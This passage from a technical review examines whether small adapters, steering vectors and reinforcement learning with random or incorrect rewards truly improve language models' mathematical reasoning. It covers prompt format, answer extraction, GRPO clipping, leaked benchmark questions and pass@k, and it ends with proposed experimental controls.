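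Venhoff and colleagues ran their own controls in the 2026 version, on the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter pairs. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Using the trained vectors with randomly chosen categories recovered 20% to 28%, and random vectors of the same size made the hybrid worse than the base model. These results rule out that any disturbance would help, but the vectors could still work mainly by keeping the model working in orderly steps until it has an answer, which a few-shot prompt also does.

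### Prompts and answer extraction

Changing the prompt can have as large an effect as training. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) made several models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", although the models had no way to run code. On MATH500, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.2% to 60.4% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 64.4%. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

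A meaningless prompt worked even better on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The Spurious Rewards team report in a blog post that a passage of LaTeX filler text raised the model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. In the team's main experiments, reinforcement learning with correct rewards raised the same model's score by 29.1 points. By the usual formula, the filler text recovered 67% of the gap without a weight update or steering vector.

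Chat templates, which wrap each question in markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, also lower the baseline. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen base models do much worse on MATH500 with the official template than without it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only restored the performance it already had with greedy decoding and no template.

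Low baselines seem to be common in this literature. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most of the papers reported scores for the models before this training that were well below the official ones, so it is unclear how much the new methods added.

*Same Answer, New Box* (2026) isolates the effect of format most directly, by keeping a model's answers fixed and changing only the program that extracts them. It also describes a study that graded checkpoints both strictly, accepting only the trained format, and leniently. Strict accuracy rose far more than lenient accuracy during training. Xiaomi's researchers similarly observed that the first steps of reinforcement learning mostly taught their model to fit its answers to the extraction program. However, another study controlled the prompt's format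 and found that part of the gain remained.

### Random and incorrect rewards

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, the rewards may not have to be correct. Shao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on the DeepScaleR problems, changing only the reward rule between runs. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH500.

| An answer gets a reward of 1 if | Gain in points | Share of the gain from correct rewards |
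|---|---|---|
| It is correct | 29.1 | 100% |
| It matches the most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 | 93% |
| It matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 83% |
| A virtual coin lands heads | 21.4 | 74% |
| It contains something in box notation | 13.8 | 47% |

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers kept only questions where the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. These wrong answers are often close to the right one, so the reward may still favour working that is mostly sound. The model also has to give a readable answer to earn the reward, so it partly works as a format reward.

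These gains hardly carried over to other model families. Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse with random and incorrect rewards, but they improved with correct ones. A gain from correct rewards is therefore better evidence of learning in these models than in Qwen models.

#### A change of method

Much of the gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from writing Python code more often. Before training, 65% of its MATH500 answers contained Python code, with made-up output. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random or incorrect rewards, over 90% of answers contained code. Averaged across the rewards, 58% of the improvement came from questions where the model switched from words to code.

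Qwen2.5-7B, the general model, shows the opposite pattern. It wrote code in 92% of its answers, but scored 39.9% with code and 61.5% without it. Switching from code to words accounted for 94% of its improvement. Both models had two methods and learned to use the better one more often. This is more than a change of format, but it requires no new mathematical ability, and a steering vector could plausibly cause it.

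The format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when Shao and colleagues also required answers to contain no Python, so the 13.8-point gain it gave without that restriction evidently came from more than readable answers. Correct rewards still raised the score with the restriction. Without it, the model trained on correct rewards used code more at first, then less as it got better at reasoning in words. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that correct rewards also teach the model something.

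#### How random rewards can have a direction

GRPO compares each reward with the group average, so random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down. But GRPO also *clips* its updates. Once a probability leaves a range around its earlier value, usually 20% either way, GRPO ignores pushes that would move it further out but still applies pushes back towards the range.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 50% has a range of 40% to 60%, so clipping limits its movement equally in both directions. For a token at 85%, the range is 68% to 102%. No probability can exceed 100%, so the upper limit never applies, while the lower limit still pushes the token back up if it falls too far. Over many updates, choices that were already likely become more likely.

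When Shao and colleagues trained without clipping, random rewards gave no consistent gain over 650 steps, though some runs improved or declined by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw the same bias in a much simpler choice between two actions with equal average rewards. GRPO drifted towards the action that was initially more likely, while the basic policy gradient method REINFORCE did not. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also concludes that random rewards act mainly by changing the entropy of the model's choices, and that lower entropy cannot replace an informative reward.

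In 2025, Shao and colleagues presented their results as support for the view that reinforcement learning brings out abilities from pre-training. They were more critical in the abstract of their February 2026 revision, where they wrote that gains from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

#### Training on one example

In a 2025 experiment, reinforcement learning on a single question with a correct answer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 26.0 points, or 89% of the gain from the full dataset. One question can't teach a model much mathematics, so most of this gain must come from using existing knowledge more reliably. The method mostly failed when Shao and colleagues applied it to other model families. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links such conflicting results to how well the model already fits the task.

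If training on one example, or with rewards set by a virtual coin flip, can produce most of the gain in a Qwen model, it's less surprising that an adapter with 13 or 256 trained parameters can too. The adapter may only have to store a preference for one method over another.

### Memorized test questions

Some answers that training brings out may be memorized. Wu and colleagues tested for this by giving models only the first 60% of each question and checking whether they could reproduce the rest word for word.

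| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

From the same partial MATH500 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The results are strong evidence that the Qwen models saw many of these questions in training. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, the developers had tried to prevent this by removing any training text that shared a sequence of at least 13 tokens with a test question, if the sequence also made up at least 60% of the shorter text.

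Memorized answers may not account for everything, since Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gets familiar benchmark questions right when the numbers change. But when they retold questions with a different story, the model stopped using code. It seems to have learned both particular answers and methods tied to familiar wording.

#### A test with new questions

To rule out leaked questions, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on another 300. Many answers have long decimals that the model almost never gets exactly right, so they gave partial credit. For a model's answer a and a correct answer b, the reward is

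r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 99 gets 0.495 and an answer of 99.9 gets 0.95.

Correct rewards improved the model steadily on problems of 5 and 10 steps. Random rewards and rewards for incorrect answers gave small, unstable gains at best, and these faded on the longer problems. Inverted rewards, which gave the highest marks to the worst answers, quickly ruined the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that the large gains from random rewards on MATH500 come from leaked questions.

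The experiment doesn't fully isolate leakage, because the new problems also differ from MATH500 in specifying the calculation completely. A model therefore gains little from switching to a better method, an important source of improvement in *Spurious Rewards*. New word problems like those in MATH500 would be a fairer comparison. The 2025 AIME comes close, since Qwen2.5 could not have seen it. Rewards other than correct ones changed the score there by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, compared with gains of about 10 points on the 2024 AIME. But the test has only 30 questions, so 4.5 points is little more than one question.

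*Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that its training problems do not overlap with the listed training data of Qwen2.5-Math, but this does not settle whether the model had seen the test questions. By contrast, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates layers that it associates with retrieving memorized answers. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model gets it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include questions that the model fixed by changing its format or method.

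Leaked questions affect many of the scores for small adapters and steering vectors, because researchers usually test these methods on Qwen models with MATH500, AMC and the 2024 AIME. Thinking Machines Lab's rank-1 experiments are less exposed to leaks because they included a Llama base model and the 2025 AIME.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

A better baseline can show how much of a gain is real, but not whether the gain involves a new ability. Researchers often approach this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt,

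pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each of two questions 5% of the time, and after training it always solves the first and never the second. With one attempt per question, the base model averages 5% and the trained model 50%. If each model gets 100 attempts per question and needs only one to be correct, the base model averages 99.4% and the trained model still averages 50%.

*Same Answer, New Box* summarizes a study by Yue and colleagues (2025) that found this kind of crossover in real models. Models trained with RLVR outperformed their base models when given few attempts but did worse than them when given many. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR does not produce fundamentally new ways of reasoning.

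Allowing many attempts per question can also make the base model seem better at reasoning than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. A fair comparison on such questions has to check the working as well as the answer.

Studies of prolonged training, such as ProRL, report that trained models solve problems that the base model failed to solve in any of its sampled attempts. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a true success rate of around 1%. Raising that rate to 90% would be very useful in practice, but it wouldn't prove that the ability is new.

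The arithmetic experiment of Wu and colleagues shows why gains in reasoning are hard to distinguish from gains in answer format. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not. The researchers attribute Qwen's success to carrying its single-step accuracy over to longer calculations.

Greater reliability alone could produce such a result. If a model gets each step right 60% of the time, it completes ten steps correctly 0.6% of the time, and at least one of 16 attempts succeeds 9% of the time. If training raises per-step accuracy to 97%, a single attempt succeeds 74% of the time, although the model performs the same operations as before. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how "new ability" is defined.

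There seems to be no published test of whether a tiny adapter or steering vector can solve problems that the base model fails in hundreds of attempts. The closest evidence is indirect. Majority voting by the untrained model did nearly as well on MATH500 as the vectors of Vakada and colleagues, so the model could already solve many of the problems those vectors fixed. The smallest adapters of Kulkarni and colleagues barely helped base models that rarely succeeded. Both results fit the idea that very small changes mainly help a model succeed more often on problems it can already solve.

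### Behaviours that accompany correct answers

Reasoning models also write differently. They express doubt, try alternatives and correct themselves, and several steering experiments treat these behaviours as signs of reasoning. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, examined whether answers with these behaviours are more often right. They had GPT-4o label 15,282 answers from 15 models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks, half of which included images. For each behaviour they computed

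lift = P(correct if the behaviour is present) − P(correct if it is absent)

The table gives the lift for the text-only models and a second measurement on 250 MATH500 problems. This measurement uses eight sampled answers to each problem from the reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, and compares only answers to the same problem so that difficult problems cannot distort the result.

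| Behaviour | Lift | Same problem, reasoning model | Same problem, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that fits the strength of the argument | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Testing alternatives | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Expressing uncertainty | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |

Only self-correction, testing alternatives and expressing uncertainty were clearly more common in reasoning models than in the other models. Depending on the benchmark, 21% to 55% of reasoning models' answers contained self-correction, compared with 3% to 15% for the other models. Well-judged confidence was about equally common in both groups.

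The large lift for confidence may be inflated, because GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labelled each response, and confidence seems better justified when the answer is known to be right. Responses with this label were correct 99.6% of the time. But GPT-4o rarely gave the label to lucky guesses, so it was not simply marking correct answers.

Nyandwi and colleagues stress that lift is not a causal effect. A model may express doubt because the problem is going badly, and it can correct itself only after making a mistake. On MATH500, reasoning models reached the right answer in 41% of responses with a detected flaw, compared with 18% for the other models, so recovering from mistakes probably helps them. But if a vector makes a model write "wait" more often, only an effect on accuracy would show that its reasoning has improved.

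### Controls that would help settle the question

Future studies of small adapters and steering vectors could separate these effects with five fairly simple controls:

1. Measure the untrained model with a good few-shot prompt and a lenient grader, and train a second adapter of the same size to produce only the right format. The better of the two scores can then replace the base score in the formula for the gap recovered. Wang and Heckel (2026) take a related approach, described in *Same Answer, New Box*, and adapt every model to the format of the test before they compare them, including the base model.
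2. Use questions written after the model's training data was collected, or generate new ones. They should include word problems as well as arithmetic, so that a model can still benefit from choosing a better method.
3. Report pass@k for the base model, the small change and full training, with k in the hundreds, and give separate results for problems that the base model never solved. If full training solves some of these and the small change solves none, then the two differ in a way that average accuracy conceals.
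4. Test tasks other than mathematics. Venhoff and colleagues say their own categories lean towards mathematical reasoning, which makes other tests difficult for their method. Adapters don't have this limitation, and the logic puzzles on which rank-8 LoRA fell well behind full fine-tuning would be a good place to start.
5. Repeat the experiment on Llama, OLMo or another family in which random rewards don't raise the score. OLMo is particularly useful because its training data is public, so researchers can search it for the test questions instead of inferring leaks from the model's behaviour.
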